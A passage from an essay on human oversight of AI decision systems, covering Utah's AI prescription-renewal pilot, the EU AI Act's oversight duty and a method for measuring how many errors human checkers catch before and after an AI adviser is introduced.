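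The 97% is too high as a measure of safety. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. If doctors disagree that often, a second doctor might have found some renewals among the other 91% that the first shouldn't have approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Still, the early data led to some changes. A State of Utah presentation lists the removal of one drug from the programme and stricter requirements for continuity of care.

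Doctronic's review stages also cover few patients for so many drugs. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. With 191 drugs, the first 250 patients average fewer than two per drug, so a problem with an uncommon drug could easily go unnoticed until doctors are reviewing only a sample.

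The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It adds that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself establish safety. The campaign group Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla worked with the board before its own launch.

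A staged design would detect more if doctors made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and if the state sent in some fictional patients with known problems. The fictional patients would also show whether reviewers are still paying attention after the AI has given a few hundred correct answers. Utah could also set in advance the results that would bring back full review, since the stages otherwise only reduce it.

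### What the EU's oversight duty covers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Under Article 14, the company that makes such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

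This would cover a European version of Michigan's fraud software, and the mention of automation bias is sensible. But it is easier for a law to make a company train the overseer and install a stop button than to make the overseer examine the findings. An official who confirms 300 findings a day with little scrutiny could still formally satisfy much of the duty.

The EU agreed to postpone these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

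The oversight duty covers only people assigned to oversee, so it doesn't reach informal onlookers. A clerk who used to notice odd orders isn't an overseer, and an employer can abolish the clerk's job and still comply fully. A chatbot that plans a hike generally isn't high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to it. The law probably couldn't do much better. It can't oblige a stranger in a café to listen, and once it obliges a clerk to review orders, the clerk's check is formal. But it could require employers to find out, before they remove people, what errors those people have been catching.

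### Counting catches before and after

An organisation can do this without a law. A few weeks of notes might have shown the hospital in Ash's study that its clerks were stopping unneeded X-rays. The procedure could go like this:

1. Follow a few dozen real plans from first draft to action, and list everyone who sees each one, including people who only copy it, carry it or sit nearby.
2. For two or three months, have all of them log what they catch: what was wrong, how they came to see it, and whether the plan changed. Promise that nobody will get into trouble over an entry.
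3. Have experts review a random sample of the plans that nobody questioned, to estimate how many errors got through.
4. Introduce the adviser in one department first, wait until people are used to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 in the same way.
5. Compare how many bad plans there were, what share of them someone stopped, and how many got through. Count the most harmful errors separately.

The third step takes the most work, but the comparison is worthless without it. Suppose that in each period a hospital department handles 10,000 orders and the experts review 1,000 of those that nobody questioned.

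| | Before the adviser | After the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 400 | 60 |
| Errors in the sample of 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Estimated errors that got through | About 380 | About 600 |
| Estimated bad orders in total | About 780 | About 660 |
| Share of bad orders that someone stopped | 51% | 9% |

The adviser reduced the number of bad orders by about a sixth, but people stopped so few of the rest that over 200 more got through than before. A manager who looked only at the log would wrongly conclude that errors had fallen from 400 to 60. The difference between 40 and 60 in the samples is only just big enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, so a small office would need to collect data for longer. Even if it never gets a reliable rate, it can see from its log which kinds of catches have disappeared.

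People who know that someone is counting will look harder, so both periods need the same log. Logging may also make managers want to turn every useful onlooker into an official checker. They should do so in some cases, as the banks did, but in others a photocopied slip like the one Beech's receptionists used is enough.

The strongest objection to adding steps is that they take time and may become a formality. The surgical safety checklist, which has the operating team pause to confirm the patient, the procedure and any worries, has had mixed results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. Ontario then had all its hospitals adopt a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et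 al., 2014) found no significant drop in deaths at 101 of them, although the hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, but some teams may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

An organisation should add a checking step only where a bad plan could do serious or permanent harm, and should test whether the step works. A hospital can plant a few errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags, and remove them before they reach a patient. If the checkers catch most of the errors, the step is probably worth the time. If they approve nearly all of them, the hospital should try giving the checkers more time, more information or feedback on what they missed. If that doesn't help either, it should drop the step and tell everyone who relied on it that the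 check is no longer done.
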